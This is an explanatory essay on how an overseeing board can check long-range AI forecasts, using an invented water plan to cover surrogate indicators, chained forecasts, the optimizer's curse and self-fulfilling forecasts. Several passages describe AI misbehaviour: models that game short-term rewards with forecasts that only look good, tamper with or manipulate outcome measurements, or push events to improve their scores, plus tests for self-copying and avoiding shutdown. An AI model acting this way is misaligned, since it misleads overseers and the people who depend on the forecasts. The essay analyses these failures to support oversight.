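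The models' forecasts about 2050 differ substantially. Opus 5's is 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's is 7.5%, so at least one of them must be wrong by 3 percentage points or more. The median of the four forecasts is 6%, so the other two must both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the forecasts are therefore roughly similar, but Opus 5's may still be right. Fable 5.1's forecast is at least three times Opus 5's, although Anthropic developed both models. The institute's panel of human experts answered a similar question in May and June 2026. Their median was 2%, which is closer to Opus 5's forecast than to the models' median.

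The panel's answers also depended heavily on the assumed speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts' median for 2050 was 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Two models could therefore agree about the dangers of advanced AI but give very different totals because they disagree about when it will arrive.

The institute calls automated forecasts a promising supplement to human ones. Its main reason for trusting the Outlook is that the best AI models now approach superforecasters' accuracy on ForecastBench. This is its weakest argument, because ForecastBench's outcomes come within a year and mostly concern ordinary events. The institute adds that models can forecast many outcomes without tiring, do their own research and use the latest news. These abilities are useful, but they don't make a probability of 0.47%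 accurate. Even if such events were common enough to study, reliably detecting that the true rate was twice as high would take about 2,100 independent outcomes.

These checks can be enough to reject a forecaster, but not to accept one. A supplier could build a water forecasting system that only reports the base rate from the 20 old plans. Its probabilities would never contradict each other, because they would all come from one table. It would never overreact to news, because it wouldn't use any, and a hundred copies of it would give identical forecasts. But it would give the authority's plan a 55% chance even if the 2030s were certain to be drier than any decade in the table.

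## Early indicators and chained forecasts

A system that only repeats the base rate can pass every check that doesn't depend on outcomes, so the board also needs evidence from events. Early indicators, such as leakage in 2028, can provide some of that evidence before 2040. But it is hard to tell how much a good leakage figure in 2028 should raise a forecast for 2040.

### The surrogate index

Economists have the same problem when they want to know how a school or training programme affects earnings many years later. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two datasets. The older one records people's early outcomes and their late outcome. The newer one, from an experiment, records who received the treatment and their early outcomes, but the late outcome hasn't happened yet.

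The researchers use the older data to fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early ones. They apply the formula to everyone in the experiment and compare the average predictions for treated and untreated people. In an invented example, each extra point in a maths test goes with £200 more in yearly earnings at age 30, and each extra point in reading goes with £100 more. If smaller classes raise maths scores by three points and reading scores by two, the estimated effect on earnings is 3 × £200 + 2 × £100, or £800 a year.

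The method depends on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** the treated and untreated groups were alike at the start, apart from differences that the researchers adjust for. Assigning the treatment at random takes care of this.
- **Surrogacy:** once the early outcomes are known, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help to predict the late outcome. This fails if the treatment also works through some other route.
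- **Comparability:** the early outcomes predict the late one in the same way in both sets of data.

Nobody can test the surrogacy assumption with these data until the late outcomes arrive. It can fail even if the treatment works entirely through the early outcomes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a hidden cause of both early and late outcomes violates the assumption and makes the index overstate long-run effects. For water authorities, good funding could be such a cause, by reducing both leakage and shortages.

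Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and tried to estimate the nine-year effect from the early results, using records of 13,725 people in three other counties as the older data.

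| Early data used | Effect so far (points) | Surrogate index's estimate for nine years (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, anyone who assumed that the effect so far would last would have overestimated the nine-year effect by more than 80%, while the index's estimate was almost exactly right. The test was a little easier because those six quarters are a sixth of the nine years. The figures imply that the index was still close for the other 30 quarters, with an estimate of 5.0 points against a true effect of 5.3.

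With only one quarter of data, the index was badly wrong. The researchers knew that six quarters were enough because they could check the index against the nine-year results. The comparability assumption also failed their test. Over the nine years, employment in Riverside was 1.1 percentage points lower than among similar people elsewhere who had the same results in the first six quarters. A gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when researchers compare treated with untreated people, but the board couldn't count on that. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points.

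*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that surrogate index estimates made after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

There is only one authority, and it either adopts the plan or doesn't, so the board has no control group and can't use the method to estimate the plan's effect. It could still use the first half of the method to update its forecast. If an analyst has records of authorities that adopted similar plans, she can estimate how often those with a given leakage figure after two years went on to meet demand. This requires only that early figures predict late outcomes as they did in the past, though a drier climate could change that relationship.

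### When the indicator improves and the outcome gets worse

In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) selected patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to continue with a drug or take a placebo. According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs died within an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms, but 43 patients on the drugs died that way, compared with 16 on placebo.

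*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines the surrogate paradox as a case where a treatment improves an indicator, and a better indicator goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. So even if old records show a strong correlation between leakage and shortages, a plan that cuts leakage could still cause more shortages.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging the danger, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises. They translate easily to leakage:

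- Could the plan do harm by a route that leakage doesn't measure? It might pay for leak repairs by postponing work on an old treatment plant.
- Could the link between leakage and shortages come from a common cause, such as funding?
- Could the plan cut leakage in places where leakage doesn't matter? If it repairs pipes in the wet north of the region, the average will improve while the dry south still runs short.

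If the answer to all three is "probably not", the board can put more trust in the indicator, but this is a matter of judgement. Statisticians have also derived conditions that rule out the paradox, and some of these conditions can be tested on data, according to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026).

The best evidence on how often early indicators point the wrong way comes from online platforms, which run thousands of experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with people from 15 platforms. Most participants thought such reversals were rare. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

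Early results do sometimes reverse, however. Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active. The overall rate of reversals is uncertain because platforms usually stop experiments that start badly and so learn little about how those would have ended. Even the longest of these experiments are short compared with a water plan.

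Participants warned that an indicator can stop predicting the outcome once people try to meet a target for it. Users who are active after seven days may tend to be active after 60, but a company that sends everyone a notification on the seventh day will raise seven-day activity without necessarily raising 60-day activity. Managers with a leakage target could likewise repair the leaks that are easiest to count.

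The workshop also found that elaborate indexes often do no better than an early measurement of the outcome itself. For the water authority, the nearest equivalent might be the gap between available supply and demand in the driest month of each year, since actual shortages are too rare to be a useful measure over two years.

### Choosing indicators by how much they should move the forecast

A useful indicator has to be uncertain now, and its result has to make a difference to the long-run forecast. Let p be the current forecast, w the chance that the indicator turns out well, a the forecast if it does and b the forecast if it doesn't. The rule against drift makes the average change zero, so the expected squared change is more informative:

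Expected squared change = w(a − p)² + (1 − w)(b − p)² = w(1 − w)(a − b)²

The second form holds because p must equal wa + (1 − w)b. Dividing the result by p(1 − p) gives the share of the current uncertainty that the indicator should remove on average.

Suppose the reservoir has a 75% chance of getting planning consent by the end of 2028. It has a 90% chance of being finished on time if it gets consent by then and a 50% chance otherwise, which gives the 80% overall chance in the earlier breakdown of the plan. If the plan can succeed only when the reservoir is finished on time, and then has a 75% chance of success, the forecast will rise from 60% to 67.5% with consent and fall to 37.5% without it. The expected squared change is 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.30², or 0.017, which is 7% of the present uncertainty of 0.24. This calculation also makes a surrogacy assumption, that consent affects the plan's success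 only through the completion date.

Dramatic events are often less useful as indicators. Finding a geological fault that rules out the site would cut the forecast to zero, but if surveyors have only a 1% chance of finding one, the expected squared change in the forecast is 0.0036, about a fifth of the figure for planning consent.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a similar measure to find early signs of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They usually asked each person to name an event that would raise their estimate if it happened by a certain year, then further events for two later years. The interviewers started with 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these years didn't suit people who expected fast AI progress, so they began asking interviewees to propose their own. Each interview produced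 a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how the probability of extinction would change. Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how each answer would change their forecast of extinction. The measure uses logarithms instead of squares, so it gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the reservoir's planning consent would remove about 5% of the uncertainty.

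Among questions that settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). But even the best interview question, on whether AI systems will seriously restrict a population's rights or access to services, would remove only 3.6% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question from the platforms.

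These figures come from only eight people, who spent a minute or less on some questions. The figures also measure how much the forecasters expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they should. When the questions resolve in 2030, the researchers can at least check whether the forecasters changed their views as much as they expected.

### Why one early result rarely settles a long-range dispute

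An indicator could also help people who disagree about the distant future, if they can agree beforehand what each result would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would most change their views on the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a journal article by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), describes the project.

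| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Answering one of the best questions is expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of opponents. Another strong question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The two camps mostly wanted different evidence, with sceptics giving more weight to demonstrations of harm and the concerned group to progress in making AI systems safe.

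The institute argues that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find a single question that would bring their forecasts together, because if one existed they would already disagree less. For example, if a sceptic would raise her forecast to 10% after some warning sign, and gives that sign a 20% chance, her forecast must already be at least 2%. If her forecast is only 0.12%, she can give that sign at most a 1.2% chance. A sceptic with a forecast that low must therefore consider any warning sign very unlikely or expect it to barely change her forecast.

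Two AI systems that give the water plan 40% and 80% could be in a similar position. Before the vote, the board should ask both systems what they would forecast after each possible result of the same indicators. If their forecasts would still be 35 points apart after every plausible result in 2028, waiting until then won't settle the dispute.

### Chained forecasts and the problem of quick rewards

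Early indicators help an overseer judge a long-range forecast. A related method uses a series of near-term checks to get a better forecast from the AI system in the first place. Arun's article *Recursive forecasting*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, describes the method and the problem it is meant to solve.

Developers train AI models partly by rewarding good answers, and they usually give the reward soon after the answer. They can base the reward on what happened if the question settles within a month, but for a question about next year they may have to rely on another model's rating of the answer. Training can then produce a model that forecasts accurately one month ahead but writes long-range forecasts that merely look good.

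Arun imagines such a model in 2032, with excellent forecasts up to a month ahead. Its three-month forecast of a presidential election is more polished than its short-range work, but events soon diverge from its reasoning, even on points it could have forecast well at short range. If the water authority's supplier trained its system this way, a superb record on ForecastBench's shorter-range questions would not reveal the problem.

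The proposed remedy is to replace the distant forecast with a chain of short ones. For an election on 7 November, it works as follows:

| Date | What the model has to forecast | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What it will forecast on 7 September about its 7 October forecast | Its answer on 7 September |
| 7 September | What it will forecast on 7 October | Its answer on 7 October |
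| 7 October | Who will win | The election result |

Suppose the forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning are 55% in August, 58% in September and 70% in October, and she wins. If each forecast is scored against the next one, and the last against the result, the squared-error penalties are 0.0009 for August, 0.0144 for September and 0.09 for October. Each forecast is scored within about a month.

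Working backward from the result shows why the chain should encourage accuracy. In October the best strategy is to state the true probability of a win, because the result determines the reward. In September it is to state the average of the probabilities that the model might give in October. If the October forecast will be accurate, that average is the probability of a win given what is known in September, by the previous section's rule that a rational forecast equals the average of later forecasts. The same argument applies to August.

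The method closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard way to train AI systems when rewards come late. That method adjusts an estimate V of how well things will turn out as follows:

New V = V + α × (r + γV′ − V)

V′ is the estimate at the next step, r is any reward received in between, γ is the weight given to the future, and α sets the size of the adjustment. In the election example, γ is 1, and r is 0 because the outcome brings no reward until the end. With α at 0.1, the August estimate of 55% would move a tenth of the way towards September's 58%, to 55.3%. Temporal difference learning teaches a system to predict better, whereas recursive forecasting is mainly meant to draw out an ability the model already has. Arun therefore hopes it might work even before any such training, if the model has good reason to expect the rewards.

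Arun gives several conditions for the method to work:

- Developers must control the rewards until the end and be able to measure the outcome. Otherwise the model could give any answers that agreed with its later ones, or tamper with the measurements.
- The model must believe that the developers will really reward it this way.
- The model must be driven mainly by reward. The method wouldn't help with one that aims to please the user.
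- Nobody should train another AI system to obtain favourable forecasts, because that system could learn to manipulate the measurements.
- The forecast should not have much influence on the outcome, a problem that affects other forecasting methods too.

Biases can also add up along the chain. Suppose the water system forecasts once a year from December 2026 to December 2039, and each forecast is one percentage point higher than it should be, given the next one. The first forecast would then be 14 points too high, so a forecast of 60% should have been 46%. Arun expects training to correct this bias, because each link produces a visible error. But if the forecasts also move by about 10 points a year as news arrives, a tester would need about 780 independent links to detect a one-point bias reliably.

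Arun's article reports no experiments. A supplier could run one within a year by forecasting the same one-year questions both directly and through four quarterly links, then comparing the Brier scores. A fourteen-year chain would still be harder to check. Unless a shortage happens first, no link in the board's chain could be compared with an outcome before the end of 2040. Until then, a system that answered 55% every year would get a perfect score.

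### Three indicators for the water plan

The board can choose its indicators in December 2026 and ask the system how each result would change the 60%. All three results would be available by early 2029. These figures are invented.

| Indicator | Chance of a good result | Forecast after a good result | Forecast after a bad result | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reservoir has planning consent by 31 December 2028 | 75% | 67.5% | 37.5% | 7.0% |
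| Leakage in 2028 is at least 6% lower than in 2026 | 60% | 66% | 51% | 2.3% |
| In a trial in 2027 and 2028, districts with higher summer prices use at least 5% less water than other districts | 50% | 63% | 57% | 0.4% |

Without planning consent, the board would have to consider other sources of water before it committed most of the construction money. If leakage stayed high, the authority would have to raise its demand forecast and find out whether the repairs were late or ineffective. If higher prices had little effect, it should remove the expected saving from the plan. The price trial removes the least uncertainty, but it is the only one of the three that measures the effect of part of the plan, provided the authority chooses the districts at random.

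If the indicators are independent and their effects on the forecast are additive, together they should remove just under 10% of the uncertainty. Three good results would raise the forecast to 76.5%, and three bad ones would lower it to 25.5%. The chance of three bad results is only 5%, but the board would learn of them about five years before the reservoir is due to open. The board would learn little from any of the indicators about rainfall in the 2030s.

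## When a plan is chosen because its forecast looks good

The checks described so far suit a forecaster that answers other people's questions. The authority's AI system also wrote the plan, and it may have drafted many plans and submitted the one with the highest forecast. This selection favours plans whose forecasts are too high. The system could have an excellent record on other people's questions and still overrate the plan it submits to the board.

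### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the system drafts ten plans, each with a true 45% chance of success. Its forecasts have independent errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.5 standard deviations, so the best-looking plan will get a forecast of about 60%.

| Plans drafted | Average error for the best-looking plan (standard deviations) | Its average forecast |
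|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 53% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 60% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 77% |

The board therefore needs to know how many plans the system considered. An AI system can write a thousand plans in the time a team of engineers needs to write one.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) revises their figures for a choice among three options. If the options are equally good, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations. If each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the error falls to 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler had originally put the error in that second case at 0.22.

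Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the error is in the estimate, not the choice. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the plan with the highest one is still the best bet, but the board should expect it to do worse than forecast. The winner's curse in auctions is similar, in that the builder who bids lowest for the reservoir has probably underestimated its cost.

The same thing can happen when a system revises a single plan step by step and keeps each change that seems to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a case that is easy to apply to the water plan. Suppose a change lowers the plan's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and the system's estimate of that effect has a standard deviation of 5 points. The change will look helpful about 16% of the time, and in those cases the estimated gain will average 2.6 points.

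Real drafts share some of their errors. If all ten are based on too wet a decade, all ten forecasts are too high, but this doesn't affect which one is chosen. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, selection adds about 8 points to the overestimate instead of 15. The shared error remains, and comparing the drafts won't reveal it.

### Correcting the winner's forecast

Statisticians correct for the curse by shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the average of all the candidates:

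Corrected estimate = average + b × (estimate − average)

b = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true values and s is the standard deviation of the errors. If τ is 1 and s is 2, b is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. An estimate 3 above the average should therefore be lowered to 0.6 above it.

For the water plan, suppose the drafts' forecasts average 45%, with a standard deviation of 5 points in their true chances and 10 points in the forecast errors. The winning forecast of 60% is 15 points above the average. The board should keep a fifth of that gap, or 3 points, which gives 48%.

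*SAGE* (2026) applies this formula to prompts that AI agents found when searching for improvements. The errors in the measured gains were larger than the true differences between prompts, so the correction was large.

Forecast errors usually grow with lead time, so the correction should grow too. In this example, the true spread stays at 5 points and the error sizes are invented.

| Lead time | Standard deviation of errors | Share of the gap kept | Corrected value of a 60% forecast |
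|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 points | 80% | 57% |
| 5 years | 5 points | 50% | 52.5% |
| 14 years | 10 points | 20% | 48% |

Shrinkage can also change which plan ranks first if some plans are harder to forecast than others. Suppose one draft relies on familiar pipe repairs, so its forecast of 56% has a standard error of only 5 points. Its corrected forecast is 50.5%, which is higher than the reservoir plan's 48%.

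Finding s is difficult. Asking the system the same question repeatedly shows how much its answers vary, but not the mistakes it makes every time. Forecasts with known outcomes would show those mistakes too, but the system has none that looked fourteen years ahead. The board can still try several values of s. If s were 20 points, the 60% would shrink to 46%.

Another option is to ask a rival system to forecast the winning plan's outcome. This removes the curse only if the rival's errors are unrelated to the original system's. If the two systems' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.6, the rival will still overrate the winner by about 9 points on average, compared with 15 for the original system.

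### Calibrated on which plans?

A forecast that already accounts for the quality of the candidate plans needs no further correction. Suppose a system's research finds favourable evidence for 80% of the plans that will succeed and for 20% of those that will fail. Its forecast after finding such evidence should depend on the quality of the pool the plans came from.

| Source of the plans | Share that succeed | Share that succeed after favourable evidence |
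|---|---|---|
| Questions set by other people | 50% | 80% |
| The system's own drafts | 10% | 31% |

A system that answers 80% both for other people's questions and for its own favourable drafts will be calibrated on the questions and badly overconfident about the drafts, although its evidence is equally good for both. If it instead gives the favourable drafts 31%, the board can choose among them without being misled, because 31% of them will succeed.

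*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) reports results from 10,000 simulated experiments. Among those selected for their impressive results, the raw estimates were too high on average. Shrinking the estimates using the correct distribution of true effects removed this upward bias.

The forecasts must also be calibrated given everything that influenced the selection, including the rival forecasts. Suppose half of all plans succeed, and the system assesses each plan in two sessions. Each session finds separate evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, so it forecasts either an 80% or a 20% chance of success, and its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But if the supplier always reports the higher forecast, only 73% of the plans reported at 80% will succeed, because the other session sometimes gave 20%.

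Searching for the plan with the best forecast can also favor plans that the system misjudges in ways ordinary questions rarely test. If the system underestimates how much water shallow reservoirs lose to evaporation, plans with shallow reservoirs will tend to get the highest forecasts. Few questions in a public test would involve them, so the error would hardly affect the system's record.

### A test with short-range plans

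The authority can test for this directly. The system drafts ten leak-repair schemes for each of 200 districts and forecasts the chance that each scheme will cut leakage by 5% within six months. In 100 randomly chosen districts, the authority carries out the scheme with the highest forecast. In the other 100, it picks one of the ten by lot. These results are invented:

| Schemes | Average forecast | Share that succeeded |
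|---|---|---|
| Picked by lot | 50% | 50% |
| Highest forecast | 72% | 57% |

An analyst who pooled the two groups would find that the forecasts were 7.5 points too high on average. Scored separately, the forecasts were right on average for schemes picked by lot and 15 points too high for schemes chosen for their forecasts. About 75 independent outcomes would be enough to detect a 15-point gap 80% of the time.

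The analyst should then look at the schemes chosen at random that also had forecasts near 72%. If only about 57% of them succeeded, the system's high forecasts are generally too high, and shrinkage should fix them. If 72% succeeded, the problem comes from how the system selects schemes, for example by writing ten versions of one scheme and choosing the version whose forecast came out highest by chance.

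The test should use as many drafts per choice as the real search did, because choosing among more drafts produces a larger error. A failure would be a serious warning about the fourteen-year plan, but a pass would be weaker evidence, since errors are probably much smaller at six months than at fourteen years.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts can also influence events once people hear them. Suppose the chance of a water shortage next summer is 10%, but if the authority announces a forecast above 30%, households will fill tanks and baths and push the chance up to 50%. Forecasts of 10% and 50% would then both be correct and pass a test of calibration, but announcing 50% makes a shortage five times as likely.

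Scoring can make this worse, because a forecaster can get a better score by causing a nearly certain shortage. If announcing a 95% chance of a shortage led to hoarding that raised the chance to 95%, her expected Brier score would be 0.0475, compared with 0.09 for announcing 10% (lower is better).

According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem made economic forecasting futile because any authoritative forecast would change the economy. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, argued that a forecaster can in principle find a forecast that matches the outcome it causes. Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of such forecasts in 2020 and called the subject performative prediction.

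The theory distinguishes two goals. A forecasting method is performatively stable if no other method would have scored better on the outcomes that followed from using it. It is performatively optimal if no other method would have scored better when each is judged on the outcomes its own use produces. In the 95% version of the hoarding example, always announcing 10% is stable but announcing 95% is optimal, and neither goal depends on whether people have water.

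Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always learn to be calibrated, however the forecasts affect events. He also shows that calibrated forecasts can still predict poorly. In his example, a forecast of 50% or less makes the event's true chance one percentage point higher than forecast, and a forecast above 50% makes it one point lower. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, whereas always forecasting 0% would score 0.01 (lower is better).

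A plan's forecast can also attract the money that makes the plan succeed. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) has a simple model for such cases:

Actual chance = α × announced forecast + (1 − α) × original chance

Suppose the water plan has a 40% chance of success on its own and lenders follow the forecast closely (α = 0.9). If the system announces 80%, the actual chance rises to 76%, and the forecast is off by only 4 points instead of 40. An analyst would need about 820 independent plans to reliably detect a 4-point error, compared with about nine for a 40-point error. A good record on such plans would show that lenders trust the system, but not that the system can tell good plans from bad ones.

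Medicine has a similar problem. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to the treatment. With invented survival rates and equal numbers of each kind of patient, the result might be:

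| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% |
| Overall survival | 50% | 40% |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model ranks patients more accurately after the hospital starts using it, because the hospital has withheld treatment from those who needed it most. A water regulator could make its forecasts look more accurate in the same way by giving repair money only to authorities with favorable forecasts.

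The paper also proves that if a model is well calibrated both before and after people start acting on it, using it has not changed the outcomes. Among authorities with a forecast 20% risk of shortage, if 20% run short before they see the forecasts and 20% still do afterwards, the warnings prevented nothing. If only 10% do afterwards, the forecasts look too pessimistic but may have helped. The board should therefore ask whether the people involved in a supplier's past cases had seen its forecasts.

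### Remedies for forecasts with influence

The remedy described earlier, a separate forecast for each action, isn't enough if lenders also read the forecast. Some Covid-19 forecasters predicted only over periods too short for new policies to matter much, but that is impossible for a plan that runs to 2040.

Scoring needs to change as well. Suppose supply has a 60% chance of meeting demand if the board adopts the plan and a 5% chance if it doesn't. A system judged only by its Brier score, where lower is better, would have an incentive to get the plan rejected, since its expected score is 0.24 with adoption and 0.0475 without. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes rewarding the forecaster partly for how well things turn out for the decision-maker and adding a suitably scaled accuracy score.

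The paper's other solution is to estimate how far the forecast was from the true probability, without rewarding predictable events. One way to do this is to take two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, under the same forecast f and calculate (f − y₁) × (f − y₂). The average of this product is (f − p)², where p is the true chance given that forecast. In the hoarding example, correct announcements of 10% and 95% both get an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster gains nothing by causing a shortage. The method needs two outcomes and the water plan will have only one, so it works only for groups of similar short-range cases.

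The authority can also measure how much announcing the forecasts affects success. In the leak-repair test, it could show the forecasts to managers in a randomly chosen half of the districts, withhold them in the rest, and compare success rates. For the main plan, it could withhold the 60% forecast from lenders until they had made their own assessments.

### Convincing reasoning that nobody can check yet

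The board will probably receive pages of reasoning along with the 60%. Nobody can yet check reasoning about the late 2030s against events, so a well-written argument may persuade the board whether or not it is right.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander tried two AI forecasters. He asked for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7% after five minutes, with four reasons and 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5–10%. But when the systems gave 1% and 2.2% chances to an AI treaty that his own movement was working for, Alexander wasn't persuaded, and he admits that he rejected them the first time they seriously challenged his views.

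Readers are not good at judging forecasts by their explanations. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied 5,190 explanations from a forecasting tournament that ended in 2015. At least three other forecasters had rated each explanation without seeing the forecast's probability. The table gives correlations from this tournament and a later study of 42,809 explanations.

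| | Tournament | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' rating and accuracy | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Readers' rating and length (square root of word count) | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| AI-based score and accuracy | 0.23 | 0.16 |

In the tournament, length was almost unrelated to accuracy. Readers also barely penalised extreme confidence, although it was the strongest warning sign of a poor forecast. The AI-based score used a language model to check for sixty patterns of reasoning, such as the use of base rates. It worked better for identifying weak forecasts than for identifying the best ones. A forecaster's accuracy in the previous season predicted her overall accuracy much better, with a correlation of 0.70.

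People wrote the tournament's explanations, and its questions settled within weeks or months. A supplier could train its system to produce the patterns the score rewards, which would make the score less informative.

Explanations can also make people follow bad advice. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict students' results or strangers' incomes with help from an AI model. People who saw a neutral explanation followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction, but they were no more accurate. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Participants learned the correct answer after every case, which the board can't do.

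A good record can add to the problem. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI advisers became more persuasive after being helpful, while human advisers did not. Human advisers also gained a clearer advantage from arguing for the correct answer than AI advisers did. A board impressed by a supplier's one-month forecasts might likewise too readily accept the supplier's reasoning about 2040.

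The best evidence about plans comes from research ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas from an AI system or from human experts. They spent an average of 103 hours each. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored effectiveness from 1 to 10:

| Source | Ideas | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness after the work |
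|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 24 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human experts | 19 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The AI system's ideas lost significantly more than the human ones (p = 0.003), although the final difference between the two groups was not significant when each idea counted once. The optimizer's curse may partly explain the larger loss. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 initial ideas per topic and used a ranking method to choose among them. The reviewers did not do this ranking, so the explanation works only if the same misleading features made ideas both rank highly and appeal to the reviewers. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may do better.

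*Idea2Plan* (2025) compared AI judges with human experts on 30 AI-written research plans. The best judge agreed closely with the experts about whether the plans met specific requirements, but all the judges wrongly marked requirements as met more often than as unmet. The test didn't cover whether the plans would work.

The wording of the question also affects how well AI judges separate good advice from bad. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested them on explanations of why a request had been refused. An explanation can give a true reason and still be bad advice if fixing that problem alone wouldn't get the request approved. Three judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct, and the ratings barely separated good advice from bad (AUCs of 0.56 to 0.62). When the researchers asked whether the suggested changes would get the request approved, the AUCs rose to between 0.67 and 0.97.

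The board should therefore ask a judge whether a particular step will produce a particular result, not whether the plan is well reasoned. But the judges in that experiment could work out the answer from the case in front of them, while no document available in 2026 shows what the result will be in 2040.

AI judges may be most useful for catching obvious mistakes. In *The Forecast Critic* (2025), language models looked for unreasonable forecasts of quantities such as product sales. The forecasts they flagged were less accurate on average, but every model also passed some very bad ones. Such a judge might detect that a demand forecast ignores the usual summer peak, but would be much less likely to detect that a plausible forecast of a region's population in 2038 is wrong.

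## When a diffuse forecast should change a decision

Even if the board comes to trust the 60% forecast, that figure is only five percentage points above the base rate. Whether the difference is enough to change a decision depends on the costs involved.

### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists have a simple model for such choices, which goes back at least to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on weather warnings. David Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets it out. A user can pay a cost C for protection against some event. If she doesn't pay and the event happens, she loses L. When the event has probability p, going unprotected costs her pL on average, so she should protect when pL is greater than C, or:

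p > C/L

Suppose a fruit grower can pay £10 to protect her crop on a night when frost would otherwise cost her £100. Her threshold for protecting it is a 10% chance of frost. If frost comes on 6% of nights, never protecting the crop costs £6 a night on average and always protecting it costs £10, so without a forecast she never protects it.

A calibrated forecaster who says 4% on half the nights and 8% on the other half is worth nothing to the grower, because neither forecast reaches the 10% at which she would protect. If another calibrated forecaster says 2% on two-thirds of nights and 14% on the rest, she protects on that remaining third, and her average cost per night falls from £6 to £4.67 (⅔ × 0.02 × £100 + ⅓ × £10).

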